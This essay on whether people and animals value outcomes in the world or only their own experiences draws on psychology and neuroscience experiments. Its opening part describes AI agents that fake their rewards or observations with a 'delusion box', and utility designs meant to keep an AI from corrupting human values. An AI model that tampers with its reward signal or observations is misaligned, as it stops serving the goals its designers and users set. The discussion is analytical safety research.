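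The goal-seeking agent has to replace its view of the world to do this. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake only the reward and still receive accurate information about everything else, much as the man on the drug knows that his sister is dead. Either agent can know what it has done, because it programmed the box itself. An agent whose score depended on its later beliefs about the world would gain nothing from faking its observations unless it also forgot that it had faked them.

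Ring and Orseau argue that an agent designed to predict its own observations would use the box too, because the box could make those observations perfectly predictable. They describe these three agents as interested only in "some inner value". Their fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, would not use the box constantly, because it learns little from observations it has written itself.

An agent's refusal to be deceived does not show that it cares what the truth turns out to be. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends on how improbable its history of actions and observations is, so it can value accurate information. In the man's place, it would want to find out what happened to the sister, but it would not mind whether she was alive.

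### Scoring the model instead of the signal

Hibbard proposed a different kind of utility function after thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he could not hear them. Their happiness was one of his motives, and he judged that they were reasonably happy. He had built his mental model from observations, but he was evaluating the dogs' condition in that model, not the silence. Because he wanted them to be well, he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were. He adds that watching a film is harmless because he uses it to update his model of a make-believe world.

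His definition has two steps. First, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, h. It chooses the model q with the highest value of P(h given q) × ρ(q), where ρ(q) is the model's probability before any evidence and is higher for simpler models. The agent then works out which hidden states of the environment, z, are likely according to q, and averages their utilities:

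u(h) = the sum of P(z given h and q) × u(h, z).

Suppose Hibbard's model gives a 90 per cent chance that the dogs are content, which he values at 1, and a 10 per cent chance that they are ill, which he values at 0. His utility is then 0.9. He could play himself a recording of contented dogs, but his model would include the fact that he had switched it on, so the recording would not make him more confident that they were well.

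Hibbard works through two small examples. In one, we can picture the environment as a lamp that stays on or off for four steps, after which chance decides whether it changes. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the lamp's next state. If it watches the lamp, it can be certain of the next state on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps the delusion box on, it loses track of the lamp and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. In the other example, the agent must infer something it never observes directly from two things it does observe, and it avoids the box for the same reason.

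These examples show that preferences about the world are coherent and that a designer can specify them precisely, even though the agent has only its own observations to work from. They do not show that every agent of this kind would avoid delusion, and Hibbard says that he is arguing by examples and has not proved a general result. In both examples the agent scores points for matching something it cannot change, so its goal is to predict part of the world rather than to affect it. It avoids the box because it needs information. Hibbard notes that if the environment were completely predictable, an agent with an accurate model would have no further use for observations. It would then have no reason either to avoid the box or to use it.

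The designer must also know something about the environment in advance. To make an agent care about John Smith's health, the designer has to describe John Smith and health well enough for the agent to find them in the model it learns. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or has to keep looking. This difficulty is close to de Blanc's problem of ontological crises. Hibbard suggests that people also learn a model of the world and then attach their motives to parts of it, such as the part that represents their mother.

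His evidence for this is his own introspection. The mathematics does not support this claim, because the same mathematics describes agents that maximise a reward signal just as well as agents that score a model.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) writes that he avoids becoming addicted to methamphetamine because his model predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He judges that future by what he cares about now, not by what he would care about as an addict. In an earlier paper, he proved that an agent that can rewrite its own program will not change its utility function if it changes the program only when it expects a strict improvement, because it judges the change by the function it already has. The proof assumes that nothing else can read or alter the program. It applies to any utility function,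 so an agent that wanted only pleasure would keep wanting only pleasure.

The sister case needs a similar rule for beliefs. Hibbard's agents keep a complete record of what they have done and observed, so if they switch on the box, they can always take that into account. The man will lose part of his record, so his utility function can express a preference about his sister only if it uses the model he has when he chooses.

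*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another, so that an AI system cannot raise its score by corrupting the human values it is supposed to serve. If we evaluated the man's future this way, we would judge his years of cheerful conversation by what he wanted before he forgot.

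## Emotional responses to imagined outcomes

Hibbard's agents give every predicted outcome a number. People rarely do that, but they often feel something when they imagine an outcome, and the feeling may guide their choices in a similar way. A mother making her will imagines her son at sixty, ill and with nobody to look after him. She expects to be dead by then, but the thought upsets her now, so she sets money aside for a nurse.

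Cases like this suggest another argument for the world-directed view:

1. When people imagine an outcome, they often have a feeling about it straight away.
2. The feeling helps to determine what they choose.
3. Both things happen with outcomes that people never expect to witness.
4. So in these cases people are evaluating the imagined outcome, not an experience they expect to have.

This argument is functional, meaning that it concerns the inputs and outputs of evaluation. Moore's point was that a feeling can cause a preference without being its target. This argument adds an account of what the feeling is a response to. None of this requires the future to act on the present. *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past* describes people as guided by present representations of possible futures, which can be as simple as "If X, then Y". The mother's representation might be "If I leave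 him the money, he will have a nurse."

Psychologists have good evidence for step 1 and more disputed evidence for step 2. Most of their experiments concern things that would happen to the participants themselves, so they provide only indirect evidence about step 3.

### Dread now and grief later

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) criticized most theories of risky choice for treating it as a calculation, much like working out expected utility. Any feelings these theories include are usually anticipated ones. For example, they count the regret a gambler expects to feel if she loses as one more consequence in the calculation. They leave out anticipatory feelings, such as her fear as she places the bet.

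Some choices seem to depend on anticipated feelings. Loewenstein and colleagues describe research by Isen, who put people in a good mood by giving them small presents, such as a bag of candy. These participants were generally more optimistic than other people about winning a lottery, but much less willing to gamble. Isen thought they did not want to risk spoiling their mood. If she was right, they were choosing partly for the sake of how they would feel, as a hedonist would expect.

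Anticipatory feelings often conflict with people's assessments of risk. Many people are terrified of plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but hardly worry about car accidents, which are more likely and probably worse than many things they do fear. A driver who skids on ice slams on the brakes when she should steer. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when fear and judgment conflict, fear often determines what people do. They suggest that feelings depend on how vivid or immediate a danger is, even when this doesn't change how bad or likely the person thinks it is.

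A frightened person may do something that she knows she will regret, which is awkward for a hedonist who thinks that people always choose by working out how they will feel later. Fear is also awkward for the functional argument, because we can't infer a person's preference from her fear alone. A woman who is too scared to fly to her brother's wedding still wants to be there.

More recent evidence suggests that both anticipatory and anticipated emotions matter. In *How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?*, Grimani, Yemiscigil and colleagues (2024) studied choices between sure amounts and gambles. Both kinds of emotion helped to explain statistically how the value of the sure amount affected people's choices, and anticipatory emotions explained more of the effect. This kind of analysis can show that feelings vary with choices as expected, but it can't rule out that something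 else causes both.

People can also use an anticipatory feeling to predict a later one. A patient who wonders how she will feel during a scan may imagine lying in the machine, notice that she is anxious, and conclude that she will be anxious on the day. This method works well only if the imagined scan affects her as the real one will and her circumstances stay the same. A hungry person, for example, may wrongly expect to enjoy spaghetti at breakfast tomorrow because imagining it is pleasant now.

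A hedonist can build on this, and might say that the feelings people have when they imagine outcomes are always previews of what they would feel later, and that people choose whatever gives the best preview. The mother's distress about her son at sixty is hard to explain this way, because she doesn't expect to feel anything by then. But before asking what such feelings respond to, we should ask how far feelings guide choices at all.

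### The gambling task

The best-known evidence comes from a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players get $2,000 of play money and choose cards from four decks, trying to win as much as they can. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, which players don't know in advance.

| Decks | Win on each card | Losses per ten cards | Result per ten cards |
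|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | $250 gained |

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks that people decide well in such situations partly because of what he calls somatic markers. These are states of the body, or the brain's representations of them, that correspond to emotional reactions to possible actions. A player about to take a card from deck B might feel uneasy, which makes her less inclined to take it.

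Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this idea in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997) by comparing healthy players with patients who had damage to the prefrontal cortex. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly from emotion or excitement, and stopped the game from time to time to ask the players what they knew. Healthy players began to react in the seconds before choosing a risky card, and began to prefer the good decks. According to the researchers, both changes came before the players could say which decks were good. On average, players had a hunch at about the 50th card and could explain the game at about the 80th.

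The patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. They showed no such reactions before choosing, and they kept choosing badly. Several worked out which decks were bad but still took cards from them.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players had known more than they said. The players had been asked vague questions, such as "Tell me how you feel about this game." Maia and McClelland put these questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, in which they rated each deck and estimated how much they would win or lose from it. Both groups answered after the first 20 cards and then after every ten.

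At every stage, most students who filled in the questionnaire could identify one of the two decks that had done best for them so far. Nearly all of those who were choosing well also knew enough about the wins and losses to justify their choices. The students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland concluded that an unconscious feeling was not needed to explain the students' choices, though they did not claim to have ruled one out.

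They didn't measure skin conductance, so the bodily reaction could still have come before the knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, repeated the experiment with 32 people, mostly postgraduates, who played for real money. Half answered the general questions and half the specific ones. Most knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before then, their skin reactions ahead of a choice did not differ between good and bad decks. Fernie and Tunney add that the difference in these reactions was never statistically significant in the 1997 experiment either.

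The reactions may not even mark a deck as bad. In the original game, the bad decks also have more variable results. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who changed the game so that the good decks were more variable. Players then reacted more strongly before taking a card from the good decks, which they clearly preferred. Sweating shows that a player is aroused, but she may be excited rather than worried.

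In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their theory had never depended on whether the players' knowledge was conscious. Its main point was that knowledge is not enough without emotion, and they cited as evidence the patients who knew which decks were bad but chose them anyway. They also asked why those patients did not have the skin reactions if knowledge alone produces them.

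Maia and McClelland suggested instead that the patients may have had trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. One of the bad decks pays $100 nine times in a row before it produces a loss of $1,250, so it looks excellent at first. Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients with the same kind of damage then did about as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues answered that dropping an old choice also requires an emotional signal to stop. This may be right, but it makes their hypothesis harder to test, because almost any failure to change course could then count as evidence for it.

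Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence note in their review that the evidence for somatic markers comes largely from this game. This evidence gives only moderate support to step 2 of the functional argument. The patients show that someone can know which choice is better and fail to make it, and a missing emotion is one plausible reason. However, the functional argument doesn't require the feeling to come before conscious knowledge. The mother knows that her son may need a nurse, and her distress may still be what gets her to write it into the will.

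A more basic limitation is that every outcome in the game is a win or loss for the player, who sees it a few seconds later. Even if somatic markers explained every choice, the result would be compatible with the hedonist view that people ultimately care only about their own experience.

### Imagined events in the brain

Players in the card game can learn from cards they have already turned, but people also have feelings about events unlike any they have been through. Benoit, Szpunar and Schacter (2014) studied these feelings in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex supports affective future simulation by integrating distributed knowledge* by scanning the brains of people imagining possible future events. They concluded that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area damaged in Damasio's patients, helps by bringing together what a person knows about the parts of the event and representing how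 the whole event would feel.

A person's feeling about an imagined event can differ from their feelings about its parts. A woman may love her noisy brother and the silent reading room at the library, but hate the thought of meeting him there. That feeling can't come from adding up how much she likes each part, and she can have it without ever having seen them together. Her brain has to combine the parts into an imagined event before she can react to it.

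*Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations* tests the related idea that imagining an event can change someone's attitudes, much as the actual event might. If someone imagines meeting a person she loves at a place she has no feelings about, some of her affection may pass to the place. Such an effect would fit the functional argument, because imagining the meeting would change how she values something in the world, not just how she values the daydream.

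Activity in the same area is also related to patience. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* reports an experiment in which Mitchell and colleagues asked people to imagine enjoyable events happening either now or in the future. The area was less active when people imagined future events. Those who showed the smallest drop in activity were the most willing, a week later, to wait for a larger reward. The researchers took this to mean that people usually imagine future pleasures less fully than present ones, and that those who imagine future pleasures more fully find them more worth waiting for.

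These findings don't show whether people value only their own experiences. The same article notes that the area also reliably becomes active when people take someone else's perspective. But Benoit and colleagues describe their subject as what it may feel like to experience an event, just as a hedonist would. A scan could show that a mother's brain responds to the thought of her son at sixty without showing whether she is concerned about him or about the experience of seeing him.

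### Fear without mental pictures

People differ greatly in how well they can form mental images, and some cannot form visual images at all, a condition called aphantasia. Studying people with aphantasia is one way to check whether someone has to picture an outcome to react to it.

Imagining something frightening can affect the body. In *Mental imagery can generate and regulate acquired differential fear conditioned reactivity*, participants learned to expect an electric shock with one image but not with another. When they later imagined the images without seeing them, the one linked to the shock produced more fear, more sweating and more activity in the insula, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Seeing the images produced a similar pattern.

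*A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* summarises evidence that people without mental imagery show less fear when they read something frightening and feel less sympathy for characters in stories. The review also reports that people with better imagery tend to feel more empathy when they read a description of someone, but not when they see a picture. This suggests that imagery matters most when people have to supply the details themselves.

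Other results suggest that people can react without imagery. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* compared three groups, made up of people with aphantasia, people simulating it, and controls. There were 95 participants, and on instruction each of them imagined a stimulus they had learned to fear ten times and a safe one ten times. The researchers counted how often this produced a detectable skin response:

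| | Feared stimulus | Safe stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 7.4 times out of ten | 6.2 times out of ten |
| Participants with aphantasia | 6.7 times out of ten | 5.9 times out of ten |

The groups did not differ significantly, but this doesn't show that they were the same. The researchers calculated that the results were less than twice as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. So we can't conclude that imagery has no effect, but people with aphantasia clearly did respond to something. As the title suggests, they may have responded to a thought such as "that's the one that hurts".

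If so, imagery may make an outcome more vivid without being necessary for an emotional reaction. This supports the functional argument, because the mother can be moved by the thought that her son will be alone even if she can't picture the room he will be in.

The second column of the table shows that participants reacted to the safe stimulus more than half the time, though they presumably had no strong preference about it. Thinking about something on instruction may be enough to produce a small skin response, so we should be careful not to read too much into these responses.

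### Choosing a future one cannot imagine

Some people can't imagine their own futures in any detail. The most famous was a man known as K.C., who suffered a head injury in a motorcycle accident. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022) explains that he could not recall any specific event from his past. When he tried to imagine what he might be doing in the future, his mind went blank. He still had general knowledge of the world and knew facts about himself.

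If people chose future rewards by imagining how it would feel to receive them, K.C. should have had trouble with such choices. He might have ignored future rewards or chosen at random. Kwan, Craver and colleagues tested this by measuring how much he discounted future rewards. Most people would rather have a reward now than later, so a delayed reward has to be larger to be equally attractive. Someone who is indifferent between $60 today and $100 in a year discounts the $100 by 40 per cent.

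In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) found that K.C., who had amnesia, discounted future rewards systematically and to a degree within the range of the healthy comparison group. The study tested only one patient, but in a later paper, *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues summed up the evidence by saying that people with amnesia do not discount unusually steeply.

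Craver and colleagues also looked at regret. Many people choose a certain £3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of £4,000. But when both chances are a quarter as large, 25 per cent for £3,000 and 20 per cent for £4,000, many of the same people choose the £4,000 option. Their choices break the rule of expected utility, because dividing both chances by the same number should not change which option is better. This is a version of a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais.

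One explanation of the Allais pattern is that people imagine how much they would regret giving up a certain £3,000 and getting nothing. In the second choice they would probably get nothing anyway, so there is less to regret. If this is right, people who can't imagine their futures shouldn't show the pattern. Craver, Cova and colleagues tested this in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel* and, as the title indicates, the pattern doesn't depend on being able to imagine one's future.

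These results count against the claim that people can value a future outcome only by imagining themselves experiencing it. This is a serious problem for hedonists who rely on previews, because K.C. had no previews of the usual kind, but hedonists don't have to rely on them. K.C. knew that money is useful and buys enjoyable things, so he could have wanted $100 next year for the sake of future pleasure without imagining any particular pleasure. Similarly, he could have known that regret is unpleasant.

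The results also limit the functional argument. If K.C. could choose sensibly without imagining the future in detail, then imagining an outcome and reacting to it is only one way of valuing it. The argument still holds, because it requires only that people sometimes choose by imagining outcomes and reacting to them. K.C. may also have had feelings about his options, which the discounting task didn't measure. The thought of more money might have pleased him even though he couldn't imagine spending it, just as people with aphantasia can react to something they can't picture.

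Imagining the future still seems to affect people's choices. Healthy people become more willing to wait for a reward when researchers prompt them to think about their own futures. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes a study in which prompting people to imagine spending the reward made healthy people more patient, but not people with amnesia. Kwan and colleagues questioned whether such prompts need detailed imagination to work. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that patients who are worse at remembering and imagining events also tend to discount future rewards more steeply. But dementia damages much else, so poor imagination may not be the reason.

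It is also unclear how these prompts work, and they may simply make people more patient by cheering them up. *A fragile effect* reports three experiments on whether happy memories have the same effect as imagined futures. Happy memories did in the first experiment but not in the other two, and in the third, only imagining the future made people more patient. So a pleasant thought is probably not enough. But *Concreteness and emotional valence of episodic future thinking (EFT)* found that the emotional tone of what people imagined affected their choices.

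*Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* points out that researchers don't usually ask people to imagine receiving the reward. For example, someone might think about a holiday in June and then become more willing to wait until June for some money. Her feelings about the holiday have affected her choice about the money. This doesn't fit the simple account that people react to each option and pick the one that feels best. She may just be paying more attention to the future, or thinking of the money as something to spend on the trip.

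### The imagined witness

The hedonist still has a good reply to the case of the will. When the mother imagines her son at sixty, she may be imagining herself at his bedside. On this reading, she is upset by the imagined experience of watching him suffer. This can upset her even though she will be dead by then, because the feeling comes from what she imagines and not from what she predicts. Step 3 would then be true, but step 4 would not follow.

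Much of the evidence fits this reading. The fear experiments involve threats to the participants themselves. When people imagine events vividly, they often do so as if they were there. According to the introduction to *The heart's eye*, vividly imagining emotional events produces stronger reactions than thinking about them in words. If people react most strongly when they seem to be present, their imagined presence may cause the reaction.

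But we can imagine a scene from a point of view without imagining that anyone is there. When a film shows a woman alone in a locked room, the audience doesn't conclude that someone is with her because the camera must be somewhere. Similarly, the mother can picture her son alone. She has to, because she is upset that nobody is with him, and he would not be alone in the scene if she imagined herself at his bedside.

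The case of the man whose sister lives on Mars raises a different problem for the appeal to an imagined witness. If he reacted only to a preview of his own experience under option B, he would imagine the chatbot's cheerful calls and feel fine. If he feels horror, he must be reacting to something else, such as his sister's death. The hedonist can say that the man is reacting to an imagined experience of watching her die. But the man knows he won't have that experience under either option, so unless he is confused, he can't be choosing A to avoid it.

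The hedonist could accept this and compare him to someone with a phobia. As Loewenstein and colleagues note, people with phobias often know that they have little to fear, but the fear still controls what they do. Similarly, the man may know that he will never see his sister's death yet be unable to stop reacting as if he would.

This is possible, but people with phobias usually treat the fear as an obstacle. Someone who is afraid of flying may take a course to get over it so that she can go to a wedding. If the man's horror were like that, he should welcome the tranquilliser that would let him choose B calmly. If he refuses it because it would make him betray his sister, he doesn't regard his horror as a malfunction. A hedonist could still insist that he is wrong about himself, but the comparison with phobias wouldn't support that claim.

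We can also test the witness reading with outcomes whose appearance is misleading. An operation that saves a man's sister might be bloody and horrible to watch, while her death from carbon monoxide might look like peaceful sleep. If he reacted only to what he would see, he should find the operation worse. Presumably he doesn't, because he knows what is happening to her. The hedonist can answer that the imagined witness knows it too, and is horrified by the peaceful scene because the sister is dying. But this explains the man's concern for his sister by imagining a witness who has the same concern.

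These arguments are about what people would probably feel, and an experiment could give better evidence. Researchers could ask parents to divide some money between themselves and a fund for their children's care after the parents die. Before deciding, one group would imagine standing at the child's bedside. A second would imagine the same room as a nurse would see it, and a third would imagine it with only the child there. A fourth would only read a list of facts about the child's condition. The researchers would measure both the parents' feelings and the amount they gave to the fund.

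On the witness reading, parents should give much less when they don't imagine being there. If the outcome itself moves them, they should still give a good deal, although perhaps less when it seems remote. Vivid images generally have stronger effects, so the researchers would need to make the scenes equally vivid or measure vividness and control for it. It would also help to include parents with aphantasia, who can't picture themselves at a bedside. If they gave as much as other parents, picturing the room would be a poor explanation of the gift.

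None of these experiments varied whether participants would be there to witness the outcome. The closest evidence, from K.C. and the participants with aphantasia, shows that some choices and some bodily reactions don't require imagining a scene in detail. This makes the witness reading less plausible as an account of every preference, but it could still be true of the many people who do imagine scenes in detail. K.C. was also choosing rewards for himself, so his choices don't test preferences about outcomes a person won't witness.

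### Feelings about fiction

Even if the mother is reacting to her son's loneliness and not to an imagined experience of seeing it, her feeling may not be a preference. People cry over novels, usually without any preference about whether the events take place. A reader who cries when a girl in a story dies doesn't want a real girl to have died. She doesn't want the death to be unreal either, since she already knows it is, and knowing this doesn't stop her crying.

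A reader who is sad about a girl's death in a novel might wish the author had let the girl live, or she might think a happy ending would have ruined the book. In the second case, she is sad about the death but prefers the story to include it. Similarly, people who enjoy horror films pay to be frightened. So a bad feeling about an imagined event does not even show that someone would rather the story left the event out.

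Meinong's comparison of desire with our reactions to art points to a difficulty for step 2, because the same feeling can guide our choices when we desire something but not when we respond to art. A theatregoer may be as frightened for Desdemona as he has ever been for anyone, but he doesn't try to save her.

The theatregoer does not believe that Desdemona's fate depends on him, or even that it is real. The "If X, then Y" thoughts that guide a choice link an action to something that would really happen. The mother thinks that if she leaves the money, her son will have a nurse. The theatregoer has no such thought about Desdemona, so his fear does not count for or against any option. The functional argument therefore has to start from feelings about what a person takes to be a possible result of her choice, or at least a way the world might turn out, rather than from feelings alone.

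Even that isn't enough to show a preference in every case, as the example of the woman who is afraid to fly shows, but it does separate the mother from the reader of the novel. Suppose the reader learns that the book is a memoir, that the death was invented, and that the girl it describes is alive and needs an expensive operation. The reader may feel no sadder than before, but she can now want the girl to recover and can help pay for the operation.

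## How animals and brains value predicted outcomes

Unlike people, rats can't tell a researcher what they were imagining when they chose, so psychologists have to infer from a rat's behaviour whether it predicts the results of its actions. Their experiments are also relevant to a hedonist idea that is hard to test in people, that an animal values an outcome only because of the pleasure it remembers or expects.

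### Habits and goals

A rat that presses a lever for food may be acting out of habit. In the past, food followed pressing and strengthened the link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so seeing the lever now triggers the press. A man who has moved house may likewise drive to his old address after work out of habit. Or the rat may have a simple model of the future in which pressing produces food, and press because it values food. Burton and Balleine (2022) call this goal-directed action in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*.

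The usual way to tell the two apart is an outcome-devaluation test. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe an early version by Adams and Dickinson:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Some of the rats then ate pellets and became ill from an injection of lithium chloride. The others also had pellets and injections, but not together.
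3. All the rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came.

The researchers withheld the pellets in step 3 so that the rats could not learn during the test that pressing now produced pellets they disliked. A rat acting out of habit should have pressed as much as ever, because pressing had never led to anything bad. A rat with a model could combine its knowledge that pressing produces pellets with its knowledge that pellets are bad, and so press less. The rats that had fallen ill after eating pellets pressed less than the others.

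So rats can choose by predicting outcomes, as the argument from the model of the future requires. The test doesn't show whether they wanted the pellets or the pleasant taste, since the illness made both less appealing.

### Learning what an outcome is worth

Balleine and Dickinson then found that making rats ill after they had sucrose was often not enough to make them work less for it. They let thirsty rats press a lever for sucrose in a single session, then gave them an injection that made them ill. The rats pressed less in the next test only if they had tasted the sucrose again in the meantime and discovered that it now disgusted them. If they had simply learned that sucrose leads to illness, they should have pressed less even without tasting it again.

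The review *Animal emotion* describes an experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for one of two new foods, high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. He then made some of them hungry and tested them with the lever delivering no food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Rats that had already eaten one of the new foods while hungry did adjust their pressing to its higher value.

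Psychologists call this incentive learning. The rat learns an outcome's value in a new bodily state by consuming it in that state. Burton and Balleine report the same pattern with thirst, drugs, warmth and sex, and *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports incentive learning in mice.

The psychologist Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats cut back on an action after its outcome had made them ill, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depended on how close the action came to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and gave them one session with sucrose as the reward. Eight rats received an injection that made them ill straight afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off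 the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, both groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less.

In a further experiment, 16 new rats all had the immediate injection, and half of them then tasted sucrose again. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less than the others did, while both groups performed the second action about equally rarely. So the change in value affected the last step before the reward immediately, but affected the earlier step only after the rats tasted sucrose again.

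Balleine and colleagues suggest that the last step depends partly on Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another, such as a bell that signals food. Dickinson and Balleine had already argued in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994) that bodily needs such as hunger influence actions through two processes, one of which is Pavlovian.

Incentive learning seems to support hedonism. If a rat has to find out how an outcome feels before it will work harder for it, then remembered pleasure seems to set the value of its goals. Burton and Balleine give a similar explanation. They think hunger changes how the rat responds emotionally when it eats, rather than acting directly on its idea of the food, and that the rat learns the food's value from this response.

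But this is an account of how the food gets its value. As with Moore's port, a feeling can help cause a preference without being its target, and these experiments don't test whether the rat wants the food or the feeling.

### A lever for salt

In other circumstances, rats change what they seek without tasting anything. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound. A tube then put a salt solution three times as strong as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by no solution. The rats did not have to press any lever. They soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

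After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, the levers came out again without any salt or sugar. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no more interest in the other levers than before.

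When the rats tasted the salt later that day, they stuck out their tongues and made other movements of pleasure about 40 times as often as on any previous day. Five days after the test, when their sodium was back to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

The rats had only ever found the salt disgusting, so remembered pleasure can't explain this. Robinson and Berridge think that the lever reminded the rats of the saltiness and that their brains re-evaluated this sensation based on what their bodies now needed. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with the idea that a cue's attraction depends on the animal's present state.

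Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed a formula for such changes. If we ignore later events, the version used for the salt experiment is

attraction of the cue = r + log κ,

where r is the value the rat has learned and κ represents its present state. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value stands. Suppose r is −2 and the need for salt raises κ to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the attraction becomes +1. Adding matters here, because multiplying −2 by 20 would make the lever more repulsive. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain why the deficiency affects the salt lever and not the others. The rat's memory of the taste has to do that.

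Expected pleasure is harder to rule out. The rats had no experience from which to predict that they would enjoy the salt, but more than 80 per cent of them showed signs of pleasure near the end of the lever's appearances, before any salt came. A hedonist might call this a foretaste of the pleasure they expected. It could equally be what Moore called a pleasant thought, which draws the animal to the salt but is not what the animal wants.

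The salt experiment doesn't contradict the work on incentive learning, because the rats were doing different things:

| | Working for an outcome | Responding to a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Pressing a lever that used to deliver food | Approaching a lever that used to announce salt |
| Effect of a new bodily state | Often none until the rat consumes the outcome in that state | Immediate |
| Need for past pleasure | The rat seems to rely on how the outcome felt in that state | None |

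Robinson and Berridge point out that in other experiments, rats with a new need for salt have failed to perform actions that would get them some. So a hedonist who bases all value on remembered pleasure is wrong about cues but may be right about many of a rat's goals. It is also unclear whether the rats at the salt lever preferred any outcome. They were chewing the metal lever even though chewing it had never produced salt, and this doesn't look like the result of comparing possible futures.

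### "Wanting" without "liking"

Berridge calls the attraction of a reward or its cue "wanting" and the pleasure of getting the reward "liking". The quotation marks distinguish these brain processes from everyday wanting and liking. Researchers measure "liking" by facial reactions. Rats and human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and Robinson argued in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998) that the brain chemical dopamine is responsible for "wanting" and not for pleasure.

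In a 2011 LessWrong post, *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Luke Muehlhauser used this work to argue against psychological hedonism. He was answering people who believe that all human action aims at pleasure, or that we could make a powerful AI safe by programming it to maximise pleasure. He first asked whether they would let scientists connect them to a machine that gave them extreme pleasure for life and then launch them into deep space. He said that most people refuse, but admitted that they may be mistaken about their own desires, so he added evidence from neuroscience.

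Some of this evidence concerns pleasure without much "wanting". People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy the taste of chocolate milk as much as ever. Drugs that block dopamine reduce the "wanting" of cocaine but not the pleasure it gives. Muehlhauser also describes mice with raised dopamine, which "want" sweet food more and work harder for it but show no more signs of enjoying it. He concludes that people and animals want some things besides pleasure.

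The evidence about the mice doesn't refute psychological hedonism, which is a claim about what people aim at. After three cups of coffee, a saleswoman may work harder for the same bonus and be no happier when she gets it, but she is still aiming at the bonus. Similarly, dopamine might make a mouse pursue the pleasure of sweet food more vigorously without increasing the pleasure it gets. A counterexample to psychological hedonism has to be someone who pursues a thing for its own sake without expecting to enjoy it.

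LessWrong's page on *wanting and liking* suggests sexual desire as an example, since people and other animals usually develop it before they have had sex and sometimes before they know what sex is. In an unpublished draft, *Liking versus Wanting*, Carruthers discusses addicts who go to great lengths to get a drug even though they don't expect to enjoy it or see anything good about taking it. He compares this with his own habit of starting another game of solitaire when he is bored with it and would rather get back to work.

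He denies that the addict is just acting out of habit. An addict who can't inject the drug will snort it, so he wants the drug and not a familiar routine. A hedonist can answer that the addict wants relief from the craving. Carruthers thinks this gets the order backwards, because the addict is distressed when a goal he already has is frustrated. But a desire can come before a feeling without being final, as with Butler's chess player. It would help to know how addicts choose between the drug and a pill that only ends the craving. Some would surely take the pill, but perhaps only because they wished they did not want the drug.

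Even if the addict is a counterexample to hedonism, he may still want an experience, such as the rush of the drug, whether or not he finds it pleasant. So the separation of "wanting" from "liking" does little to support the world-directed view. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested that people might want a dopamine hit as well as pleasure, in which case a good enough machine would just have to stimulate both.

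The philosopher Timothy Schroeder also argues that Berridge's arguments against hedonism don't succeed on their own. In the abstract of a talk, *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together* (Schroeder, 2014), he says the neuroscience can refute hedonism if we add some philosophical principles. A principle must connect the brain processes to what a person ultimately wants, and his own theory of desire offers one.

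### Is everything learned through reward about reward?

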